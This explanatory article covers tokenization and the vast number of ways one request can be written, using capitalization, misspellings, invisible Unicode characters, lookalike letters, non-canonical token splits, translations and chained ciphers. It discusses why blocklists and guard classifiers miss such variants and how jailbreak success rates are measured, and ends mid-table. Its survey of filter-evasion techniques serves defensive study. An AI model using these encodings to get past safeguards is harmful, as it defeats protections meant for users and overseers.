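# Why one request can be written as many token sequences, and what this means for defending language models against jailbreaks

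## What does a language model receive when someone makes a request?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and put further safeguards around them. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

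Many jailbreaks exploit the fact that one request can be written in many ways. Someone who wants to know the capital of France can rephrase the question, misspell it, or write it in Finnish or Morse code. Each text that makes the same request is a *version* of it. A capable model can answer many versions, and a safeguard has to handle whichever one arrives. The model receives each version as a sequence of numbers, which partly determines how hard the safeguard's task is.

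### From characters to vectors

The question "What is the capital of France?" takes four forms on its way into a model. The last row of the table uses the dimensions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models that anyone can download.

| Form | The question in that form |
|---|---|
| Characters | 30, counting spaces and the question mark |
| Bytes | 87, 104, 97, 116, 32, 105, 115 and so on, up to 63 |
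| Tokens | "What", " is", " the", " capital", " of", " France", "?" |
| Vectors | 7 lists of 2,880 numbers each |

The bytes come from UTF-8, the usual code for storing text. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and UTF-8 assigns each character one to four bytes, as *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) sets out. Plain English letters need one byte each, and an accented letter such as é needs two.

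A *tokenizer*, a program separate from the model, then cuts the text into *tokens*. These are chunks, often a word or part of one, that the model handles as single units. Each token has a number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the numbering differs between tokenizers. The token " is" has the number 318 in the walkthrough *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), while the programmer Simon Willison gets 374 with GPT-4's tokenizer. The space before "is" is part of the token. Capitalization also changes the token, so a question that starts with "what" has a different first token from one that starts with "What". Tokenizers split numerals in ways that look arbitrary. In the walkthrough, 127 is a single token, but 677 and 804 are each split into two.

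The model looks up each token number in a table and replaces it with a *vector*, a list of numbers learned in training. As AI Engineer, a site for software developers, explains, the size of the token number has no meaning, so token 318 need not resemble token 319. The gpt-oss table has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers, or about 579 million numbers in all. The seven vectors then pass through a stack of layers (36 in the larger gpt-oss model), which adjust the vector at each position based on those before it. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

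In a chatbot, the user supplies only part of this sequence. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a chat format that uses special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. In this format, instructions from the system and the application's developer outrank those of the user.

### Byte-pair encoding and the canonical tokenization

Most current tokenizers rely on *byte-pair encoding*, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation programs, which at the time used fixed word lists and handled rare words poorly. Their method starts from single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary,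 and the designer has to choose only the number of merges.

Sennrich and colleagues show this with a dictionary containing "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges produce "r·", "lo", "low" and "er·", where "·" marks the end of a word. The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, but the tokenizer can still split it into letters and apply the four merges in order, which produces "low" and "er·".

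GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, builds its vocabulary from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so it can represent any text. Adding 50,000 merges and one special token for the end of a text gives 50,257 tokens, according to *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2024). The gpt-oss vocabulary is about four times as large.

The tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order until none fits any more, so a given text always yields the same tokens, called its *canonical tokenization*. The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary after merging, so other sequences can spell the same text. In the toy example, the vocabulary still contains "lo", "w" and the single letters, so "lo", "w", "er·" also spells "lower", as do seven other non-canonical sequences. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) defines a tokenization of a text as any sequence of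 vocabulary tokens that joins up to form it. For example, the tokenizer of Llama 3, a downloadable model from Meta, cuts "penguin" into [p, enguin], but [peng, uin] is also a valid tokenization.

All these sequences decode to exactly the same characters, so any difference in the model's output must come from the tokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses this to isolate its effect. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance on randomly chosen unfamiliar tokenizations. However, such tokenizations can also weaken refusals.

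Someone who types into a chatbot cannot choose how the text is split into tokens, because the service runs its own tokenizer on it. As Geh and colleagues note, a text-only interface prevents attacks that depend on choosing the split, but it doesn't protect models that people run on their own machines. Any user can still respell a word, for example by typing "capitall", which changes the text and therefore its canonical tokenization.

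### Intent, text and token sequence

The *intent* of a request, meaning what the person is trying to obtain, is easy to confuse with the text that states it and the token sequence that encodes the text. One intent can be expressed in a very large number of texts, and each text has one canonical token sequence and usually many others. A token sequence decodes to a single text, but the text does not determine the intent behind it. For example, a pupil revising for a geography test and a pupil cheating in one may type the same question about France. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the same difficulty with threats of violence, where a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern across a long conversation.

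Developers want to rule out certain intents, but their software can work only with texts, token sequences and whatever the model computes from them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a corresponding distinction between semantic rules, such as "no instructions for illegal activities", and syntactic rules, such as "no word from this list". A program can reliably check syntactic rules, but semantic rules, which are closer to what developers care about, are much harder to check.

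As a workable test, two texts make the same request if a full answer to one would also be a full answer to the other, whatever the facts turn out to be. The last condition is necessary because different requests can happen to have the same answer. "Paris" answers both "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the largest city in France?", but for Australia the answers are Canberra and Sydney.

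Translations pass this test, and so do *encodings*, which are versions made by a reversible rule, such as a cipher or a list of character numbers. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a forbidden text remains just as forbidden after a reversible transformation if the recipient can undo it. Whether an encoding counts as the same request therefore depends partly on the recipient. For example, a list of character numbers conveys the request only to a model that can decode it.

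Even in plain English, the boundary between rewording a request and changing it is unclear. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a study of how models generalise from memorised facts, uses nineteen wordings to ask for a country's capital. "Which city is recognized as the capital of France?" clearly makes that request. "Do you know the capital of France?" is literally a yes-or-no question, and "The capital of France is" is an unfinished sentence. Another wording asks for the principal city of the government, which works for France but arguably not for the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam but whose government sits in The Hague. The number of versions of a request therefore depends on how strictly one defines "the same request".

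### Where safeguards act

A *blocklist* is a list of words, phrases or patterns. It acts on the text, and the software rejects any text that contains a listed item. Blocklists are old but still in use. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists them among the company's detection tools, along with classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden material.

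A *guard classifier* is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden. A classifier that runs before the main model has to recognise the request in whatever version the user chose, while one that runs afterwards can check the answer instead. For its image generator, OpenAI uses a monitor that checks all incoming text and images, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Guard classifiers for text are often language models themselves, so they have their own tokenizers and gaps in training.

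*Refusal training* makes the main model itself likely to refuse certain requests, without a separate filter. OpenAI has acknowledged that a focus on refusals can make a model brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. For GPT-5, it introduced training that rewards safe output and puts less weight on classifying requests as permitted or forbidden. Developers can also attach classifiers to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added such classifiers with GPT-5.6 to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

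OpenAI monitors accounts for behaviour that spans more than one message. Human reviewers look at conversations that automated systems have flagged, and OpenAI can limit or close an account. It also makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Account monitoring can help detect someone who submits hundreds of versions of one request, because the failed attempts leave a record.

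A downloadable model lacks most of these layers unless whoever runs it adds them. OpenAI warns that developers who use gpt-oss may need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models it hosts.

### Jailbreaks and success rates

Some jailbreaks work for one request and fail on the next. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new method for each request. Such methods can also work on later models. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Low-skill attacks succeeded in 98 to 100% of cases in every domain tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism.

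Figures like these are *attack success rates*, meaning the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains a forbidden answer within a stated number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, not attempts, so a request can count as a success even if the attack fails 49 times and works on the fiftieth.

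One critique examines a published comparison in which a new attack scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31 on the same Llama 2 model. The new attack sampled 392 answers per request and selected the most promising one, while the older attack sampled only one. A request that gets through once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392, so the two scores measure different things.

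Simply repeating a request can even have the same effect as a jailbreak. An earlier study sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model and found a success rate of 0.31 with one answer per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts but counted a success if any of 50 answers qualified, and found a rate of 0.83. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the second experiment used a different judge and a setting that makes answers much more random. Still, it would be unwise to credit an attack with a success rate of 0.8 before checking how often plain repetition succeeds.

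OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for each attacker budget, meaning the number of attempts an attacker gets. The model passes at a given budget only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. The tests leave out the classifiers that protect the model in normal use, so they measure the resistance of the model alone rather than of the whole service.

A success rate also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. One of the 160 prompts asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which few providers, if any, prohibit a model from explaining. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

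The judge, often another language model, makes mistakes as well. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to exactly half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it correctly flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. If the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%, the measured rate is 60%, and the second model looks less safe although it is not. Such errors can also make one attack look more effective than another. Attacks that add garbled text may lead a model to invent an answer, which a judge can mistake for real help.

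## In how many ways can one request be written?

The number depends on which features of the request can vary. Someone can change its wording, letters, language or encoding, and whoever runs the tokenizer can also change where the text is split into tokens. Letters and token splits follow fixed rules, so counting their variants takes only arithmetic. Wording is harder to count because no formula generates every sentence with a given meaning. The best evidence on wording comes from machine translation, where researchers need to recognise correct translations that differ from a human translator's.

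### Wording

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to record as many correct translations of a sentence as possible. Annotators typed alternatives for short phrases into a web tool, then combined the saved sets into longer phrases. One example is a Spanish phrase meaning "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi". The paper lists five ways to write "prime minister", including "premier" and "head of government". Each fits both "the Italian ..." and "the ... of Italy", which gives 5 × 2 = 10 titles. The name can appear with or without "Silvio", and there are three ways to arrange the name and title. Together these choices give 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 phrases from 13 typed entries.

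The tool stores these choices as a network in which each path is one complete sentence. Every independent choice multiplies the number of paths. The annotators built such networks of English translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, with an average length of 24 words. Each network took one person two to two and a half hours to build. The table shows the median number of English translations per original sentence.

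| Networks included | From Arabic | From Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1.5 million | 5.2 million |
| Two annotators | 47 million | 110 million |
| All annotators | 21 billion | 26 billion |
| All annotators, with their phrases mixed | 210 billion | 850 billion |

Mixing phrases adds sentences that no single annotator's network contained, such as "the approval level was practically zero" in one of the paper's examples.

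These totals depend heavily on how the annotators worked. Native speakers of Chinese who started from the Chinese sentence produced a median of 100,000 English versions each. Native speakers of English who started from a good translation produced 170 million, and those who could also see three other translations produced 7.8 billion. The sentences were the same each time, so the counts partly measure how many alternatives the annotators thought of.

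Some of the recorded sentences are also faulty. Three English speakers judged 1,836 sentences from the networks, and 90% of these seemed grammatical to at least one of them. That standard is lenient, and sentences picked at random may well be worse, because Dreyer and Marcu had picked the ones closest to existing translations. But even if only 1% of the 21 billion sentences were acceptable, 210 million would remain.

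Dreyer and Marcu also tested whether the networks contained translations that other people had written independently. For each original sentence, they calculated how many word edits would turn such a translation into the nearest sentence in the network, as a share of its length. The average was 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, or roughly five and eight edits in a sentence of 24 words. So even a network with billions of sentences usually lacked another translator's exact wording.

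About half of the edits were minor, involving optional words such as "the" and "of", obvious substitutes such as "this" for "that", and alternative spellings. Adding a third annotator's work changed the distances by no more than 1%, although each new annotator greatly increased the number of sentences. Part of the gap may come from the Chinese originals. Chinese leaves more unstated than English, so two translators can defensibly read the same sentence differently, and their translations are then not strict paraphrases of each other.

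A Czech study found a similar lack of overlap. In *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013) asked six translators to spend up to two hours on each English news sentence. The resulting dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), has 15,431,447 Czech sentences, an average of about 309,000 for each English one. For 25 of the English sentences, two translators each built a set of translations. On average, only 4.4% of the translations in the two sets combined appeared in both.

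Small differences between the translators could produce this result. Suppose a sentence has ten places where the wording can vary. If two translators share three quarters of their options at each place, they share only 0.75^10, or about 6%, of the full sentences.

Short questions have fewer wordings, but the same multiplication applies. A request for the capital of France can start with "What is", "What's", "Which city is" or "Tell me", continue with "the capital" or "the capital city", and end with "of France" or "of the French Republic". That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 wordings, and an optional "please" doubles them to 32. Someone can also put any amount of harmless text before the question, so the number of wordings is unlimited unless the length is limited.

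### Letters and invisible characters

"What is the capital of France?" has 24 letters, and each can be uppercase or lowercase, so the question can be capitalized in 2^24 = 16,777,216 ways. Most look odd, like "wHaT iS tHe CaPiTaL oF fRaNcE?", but anyone who reads English can read them.

Misspellings add more ways to write the request. Replacing one of the 24 letters with any of the 25 others gives 24 × 25 = 600 texts. There are 276 ways to choose two letters, so two replacements give 276 × 25 × 25 = 172,500 texts. A replacement can also produce a different word, such as "capitol" (a building) from "capital", though most readers would treat it as a spelling mistake. These counts don't show which of the altered texts still make the same request.

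Some changes to a request are hard or impossible for a reader to see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that take up no space on the screen and letters from different alphabets that look alike, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) included both kinds of change among the 19 encodings they used to test guard classifiers in *Unread or Unenforced*. The France question has 29 gaps between neighbouring characters. Leaving each gap empty or filling it with one particular invisible character gives 2^29 = 536,870,912 texts that look the same to a reader. Replacing any selection of the question's four Latin a's with Cyrillic ones gives 2^4 = 16 texts that look nearly the same. A chatbot user can type or paste any of these.

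### Token cuts

The same 29 gaps limit the number of ways to cut the original question into tokens. A tokenization either cuts at a gap or does not, so there are at most 2^29 tokenizations. A tokenizer could reach this maximum only if its vocabulary contained every stretch of the text, including "ital of Fr". In practice, as Zheng and colleagues point out, byte-pair tokens do not run across the spaces between words. This forces a cut before each of the five spaces and leaves 24 free gaps, so the maximum falls to 2^24, the same as the number of capitalizations.

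The true number depends on the vocabulary, and a short recursion gives it. Let W(i) be the number of ways to cut whatever remains after the first i characters. At the end of a text with n characters nothing remains, and there is one way to cut nothing, so W(n) = 1. For every earlier position:

W(i) = the sum of W(j) over all j > i for which characters i + 1 to j form a token.

To count the ways to finish from a given position, one takes each token that could come next, finds the number of ways to finish after it, and adds these numbers. The calculation runs backwards from the end, so the later values it needs have already been computed. The table applies it to "lower" with the toy vocabulary of Sennrich and colleagues, which contains the single symbols plus "r·", "lo", "low" and "er·".

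| Text that remains | Possible next tokens | Ways to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 1 |
| · | · | 1 |
| r· | r, r· | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| er· | e, er· | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| wer· | w | 3 |
| ower· | o | 3 |
| lower· | l, lo, low | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |

Counting its end mark, the word has six symbols and five gaps between them. If the vocabulary contained every run of adjacent symbols, the word would have 2^5 = 32 tokenizations instead of nine.

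Zheng and colleagues use this recursion to pick tokenizations at random, each with equal probability. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the same recursion for a network in which every link is a token and every complete path is a tokenization. Dreyer and Marcu's networks of wordings have the same basic structure.

Real vocabularies are much larger than the toy one and can come closer to the maximum number of tokenizations. GPT-2's tokenizer normally turns "the" into the single token 1169. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) also lists the pairs "t", "he" (83, 258) and "th", "e" (400, 68). Splitting the word into three single letters gives a fourth tokenization, and four is the maximum for a three-letter word.

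*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 tokenizations of "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary. Six letters can be split in at most 32 ways, so the count presumably includes the mark that this tokenizer puts before a word, which raises the maximum to 64. The paper's one-paragraph abstract has more than 10^267 tokenizations.

Counting the possible tokenizations is easy, even though listing them is not. For the France question, a computer has to look up at most 30 × 31 / 2 = 465 stretches of text in the vocabulary. However, we cannot tell from the count how a model responds to each tokenization. In the same 2024 paper, Geh and colleagues proved that finding the tokenization with the highest probability under a model is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all cases quickly.

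A few vocabularies contain duplicate tokens, so one way of cutting a text can correspond to several sequences of token numbers. *Adversarial Tokenization* reports that Gemma 2, a downloadable Google model, has two token numbers for the letter "q". Geh and colleagues found 8,381 pairs of tokens in its vocabulary that decode to the same string.

### Translations and codes

Translation adds fewer versions than capitalization, but the translations differ far more from the original. The language-learning company Duolingo keeps lists of acceptable translations to grade its users' answers. *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education* (Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues, 2020) presents such lists for short English prompts like "is my explanation clear?". In the training data, the average prompt had 56 accepted translations into Vietnamese, 63 into Hungarian, 132 into Portuguese,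 280 into Korean and 342 into Japanese.

These averages add up to about 870 translations in only five languages. They are rough guides to a typical prompt, since the company left out the tenth of prompts with the most translations and the tenth with the fewest. Its comparison also ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, which would have multiplied the totals without adding new wording. The size of a layer is a poor measure of how hard it is to handle. Converting text to lower case reduces all 16,777,216 capitalizations of the France question to one, but no equally simple step translates Korean into English.

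Codes give much larger numbers. A substitution alphabet replaces each letter with a fixed letter, and no two letters share a replacement. The first letter has 26 possible replacements, the next has 25, and so on, so there are 26! alphabets, or about 4 × 10^26, including the ordinary one that changes nothing.

The France question uses only 14 different letters, so alphabets that differ only in the other 12 letters encode it identically. That leaves 26!/12!, or about 8.4 × 10^17, different encoded texts. The best-known codes of this type produce very few of them. The Caesar cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and only 25 shifts change the text.

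In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) treats encodings in general as reversible functions. If f turns a text s into another text, an inverse f⁻¹ must recover the original, so that f⁻¹(f(s)) = s. Huang allows small losses that do not affect the content, such as losing the distinction between capital and small letters.

Reversible rules can be chained. In Huang's example, a text goes from English into German, then into leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, and finally into Morse code. If the three rules are f₁, f₂ and f₃, the result is g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s))). A recipient has to undo the last rule first, so the inverse is g⁻¹(t) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(t))), where t is the encoded text. Translation is only approximately reversible, because translating a sentence into German and back can change its wording.

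The order of the rules can change the result. Take the word "of", whose character numbers are 111 and 102. Reversing the word and then converting it gives "102 111", while converting it first and then reversing the digits gives "201 111".

Huang collected 20 rules, including Morse code, several ciphers and various ways of reversing text. If no rule appears twice, there are 20 × 19 = 380 chains of two and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 chains of three. Some orders make no sense. For example, a rule that rearranges words has to come before one that turns the text into binary digits. Even with these limits, thousands of chains remain, and a program can encode and decode text with them.

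### Combining the layers

Some of these counts can be multiplied. If a substitution alphabet preserves capitals, each of the 8.4 × 10^17 encoded texts has 2^24 capitalizations, giving about 1.4 × 10^25 different texts. Multiplying the counts for all the layers would give the wrong total, for several reasons.

One layer can remove the variation in another. Morse code doesn't distinguish capital from lowercase letters, so every capitalization of the France question gives the same Morse text. Japanese script doesn't either, so translating the question into Japanese removes the factor of 2^24. The translation also differs from the English in length and spacing, which changes the number of token cuts and the number of places for invisible characters.

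Different chains of transformations can also produce the same text, so counting every chain as a new version would count some texts more than once. Reversing "France" and then moving each letter three places along gives "hfqduI", and so does doing the two steps in the opposite order. Applying two substitution alphabets in a row has the same effect as applying a single one, which the figure of 26! already includes. Shifting the letters by 13 places twice restores the original.

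The ways of cutting a text into tokens must be counted separately because they do not change the text. To find the total number of token sequences, one would collect all the different texts, run the recursion on each, and add the results. Multiplying the number of texts by one fixed number fails because "capital" and "CAPITAL" may contain different numbers of substrings that are also tokens. If a chatbot accepts only text, each text adds one sequence to the total.

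The number of ways to write a request in a given number of tokens can't exceed the number of possible token sequences of that length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position has 10^5 options, so there are (10^5)^10 = 10^50 sequences of ten tokens. This total includes all requests and answers of that length, in any language, and a lot of nonsense. It also includes sequences that a tokenizer would never produce from text, such as "th" followed by "e" in GPT-2.

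Versions of one request are a tiny part of such a space. A 24-word English sentence has at least 24 tokens if no token spans more than one word, and 24 positions allow 10^120 sequences. The largest median in Dreyer and Marcu's study was 850 billion sentences. Even if the real number were a trillion times higher, fewer than one sequence in 10^95 would be a version of the sentence. Choosing tokens at random would almost never produce one, but a person or program that starts from the request can produce them easily.

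### Possible, readable and answered versions

All these figures count *possible* versions, meaning texts from which some recipient could recover the request. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) describes the set of versions as infinite, which is true if texts can be any length. A real model accepts a limited number of tokens, so its set is finite but still far too large to list.

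How many of these a reader understands depends on the reader and on what else the message contains. Most people can read odd capitals, but they usually need the key or some codebreaking to read a sentence in a randomly chosen substitution alphabet. No fixed number of wrong letters makes a sentence unreadable. Two rarely cause trouble and twenty probably would, but people will differ about the cases in between.

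A model can answer some versions of a request that people can't understand, and may not answer others that people understand. Goldstein and colleagues wrote the France question as 30 numbers, one for each character, and included computer code that explained the scheme. Few people could read the numbers without a table. The two larger versions of Llama 3.1 answered "Paris", while the smallest kept repeating "World!".

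A model can also do worse on text that looks the same to a human reader. OLMo 2, one of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, kept only 73% of its normal performance on random tokenizations. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that the loss also varies by language and task. Zhang and colleagues tried 19 encodings, and a guard classifier's underlying language model never recovered the original text from some of them.

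A model may understand a forbidden request and still refuse it, so Goldstein and colleagues distinguish all the paraphrases of such a request from the subset that gets past the safeguards. Only part of this subset helps an attacker, since the model must also understand the paraphrase and give a useful answer.

Nobody can try every version, so researchers test a sample and estimate the share that succeeds. Even a small share can be a large number of texts. If one in a thousand capitalizations of a 24-letter request succeeded, there would be about 16,777 working versions through capitalization alone.

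## Why can a list of forbidden text not cover them?

A blocklist compares the text of a request with its entries, so it stops only the versions that match one. How many versions match depends on the kind of entry and on how the software processes the text before comparing it.

### Exact strings, patterns and normalization

The simplest entry on such a list is an exact string. Suppose the owner of a quiz website doesn't want its chatbot to give away the capital of France, and blocks every message that contains "capital of France". The filter stops "What is the capital of France?" and "Tell me the capital of France". It misses "What is France's capital?" and even the first question if it is typed with two spaces before "France".

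A *regular expression* is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `capital( city)? of (France|the French Republic)` matches four phrases, because the question mark makes " city" optional and the vertical bar allows either name for the country. Some patterns match infinitely many strings. A plus sign means "one or more of the preceding character", so `Fra+nce` matches "France", "Fraance", "Fraaance" and so on. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes filters that combine keywords and patterns into a threat score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can reject the prompt, ask the user to clarify it, or remove part of it.

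*Normalization* rewrites text to a standard form before a filter checks it. The filter can convert text to lower case, delete invisible characters, and use a table of lookalikes to replace Cyrillic letters with Latin ones.

Each kind of variation needs its own step, and designers overlook some. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, used a list of refusal phrases to detect when a model had declined a request. The list had only straight apostrophes, but two of the models often wrote curly ones, so at least 80 of the 472 answers counted as successful attacks were refusals.

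Other steps lose information. The digit 1 stands for an i in "Par1s" but for an l in "capita1". A rule that always turns 1 into i changes "capita1" to "capitai" and also garbles ordinary numbers. A filter can reduce this problem by checking several copies of the text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) presents CASCADE, a system with such a filter for screening text that reaches AI applications. The filter tests 93 regular expressions against the original text, a normalized copy, a lower-case copy and a copy with repeated characters compressed. It also decodes seven common encodings, including ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Text written in a randomly chosen substitution alphabet would still reach the regular expressions undecoded.

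Normalizing characters also doesn't change the wording. After every step above, "the capital of France" and "France's capital" are still different strings, and any translation is a different string too.

### Why more entries do not close the gap

Someone has to write each entry in the list, usually after seeing or imagining an attack. Brian Hayes describes this problem with early e-mail filters in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007). A user might reject messages with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line, and then need a new rule when the next message advertised "Cheap softwares!!".

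An attacker needs only one version of a request that is not on the list and that the model will answer. A list of a million complete sentences would cover less than 0.005% of the 21 billion translations in Dreyer and Marcu's typical network for an Arabic sentence, and even that network was missing some translations.

Shorter, broader entries catch more rewordings, but they can also block harmless requests that use the same words and still miss unwanted requests worded differently. If the quiz website blocked every message containing both "France" and "capital", it would also block "When did France abolish capital punishment?" and "How much capital do I need to open a bakery in France?". It would still let through "Which city is the seat of the French government?". Adding "French" and "city" to the list would stop that question, along with harmless ones about French city breaks.

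The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against relying on such lists to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a CV or a web page. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

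### Harmless text that lists have blocked

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot stopped with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Willison (2024) lists six names that triggered it and notes that many belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The filter affected only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's programming interface to the same models.

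The filter couldn't distinguish one David Mayer from another, so it blocked harmless questions about anyone with that name. It also missed variant spellings such as "David Meyer", which IFLScience found ChatGPT would readily repeat.

However, 404 Media reported that the chat still failed when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, probably because the model reversed the letters and the filter then matched the name in its answer. An output list can therefore catch a string however the user disguised the request, as long as the answer contains it in plain text.

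In another example, a component of CASCADE looks for words such as "password", "token" and "secret", which might indicate that an application is leaking credentials. Its designers meant it for outputs, but in their test the software applied it to the first 100 characters of each input. The system rejected 20 of the 21 harmless texts that had such a word in those characters. The rejected texts included a question about resetting a forgotten password and a request for advice on creating strong passwords.

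### Six hundred quintillion spellings of one drug name

E-mail filters had to deal with many versions of the same text long before chatbots did. Much of the spam of the early 2000s advertised Viagra, and its senders respelled the name to get past filters. The antispam company Commtouch counted more than 50 spellings in 2003, according to Route Fifty's *50 ways to please your lover, and other spam tricks, continue* (2004). A web page by Rob Cockerham, which Hayes discusses, puts the number of possible spellings at 600,426,974,379,824,381,952.

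Cockerham began by listing the characters that could represent each letter: 3 for V, 12 for I, 17 for A, 2 for G and 3 for R. The word has two A's, so this gives

3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings.

He then put an extra character before the word, after it and in each of the five gaps between its letters. Each of these seven characters could be any of 192 printable ones, which multiplies the count by 192^7, or about 9.6 × 10^15. He later added a few more substitutes for letters, which raised his total to about 1.3 × 10^21.

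Hayes did not find the number credible, because a spammer's text has to get past a computer and still make sense to a customer, and a word with random characters in every gap usually makes sense to neither. Hayes also points out that if any number of extra characters were allowed, "vicar general" would count as a spelling of Viagra, since it contains the six letters in order. A pattern loose enough to match every such spelling would therefore also block legitimate mail that mentions a vicar general.

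Hayes would limit the insertions to punctuation and spaces but also allow doubled letters. He gives no exact total but thinks "at least a million" is a safe estimate. If each of the five gaps inside the word is either empty or contains a full stop, there are 2^5 = 32 arrangements, and 32 × 62,424 is about two million, which supports his estimate.

Spammers used very few of these possibilities. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of "Viagra", then searched for each in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. The ordinary spellings "Viagra", "viagra" and "VIAGRA" were by far the most common. Some disguised spellings were also common, such as "V1agra", which appeared more than 400 times. A few, such as "VtAGGReA", appeared only once.

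Hayes's search could find only spellings that appeared in the messages he read, so the archive may well contain more than 113. But if senders had routinely generated a new spelling for each message, the 10,000 messages would have contained many spellings that occurred only once. Hayes infers that a few people sent most of this spam and reused their spellings for months. A fairly short list could therefore have caught a lot of it.

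Disguise can even make spam easier to detect. By 2007, many e-mail filters learned from messages that people had already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. In the simplest version, a word's score is its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in all messages. The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, popularised this approach. His formula combines the scores a and b of two words into

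ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Two words that each score 0.9 have a combined score of about 0.99. The word "Viagra" might appear in a message from a doctor, but few legitimate senders write "V1agra". After the filter has processed a few messages containing the disguised spelling, that spelling can become stronger evidence of spam than the correct one. A new spelling has no score yet, but other words in the message may still identify it as spam.

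Graham argued that spammers could get around any other barrier, but they still had to deliver their message, and software could learn to recognise it. A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam, although some spammers were now writing messages to defeat such filters.

This success is only partly reassuring for chatbots. A spammer has to reach many people to make money, so a filter that stops 99.7% of messages damages the business. But someone who wants one forbidden answer can keep sending versions of the request until one works. The chatbot user also sees the result of every attempt, while a spammer often does not. Hayes cites a review by John Graham-Cumming, which concluded that attempts to corrupt spam filters by adding innocent words were likely to work only if the sender could find out which messages had got through.

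### What keyword and pattern filters catch

Recent tests show how much filters for language models miss. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested whether filters could find instructions planted in legal contracts to mislead an AI reviewer. They wrote five regular expressions based on publicly known attack phrases before seeing how they performed on any contract. The table compares the results with those of two rule sets from the CASCADE study.

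| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
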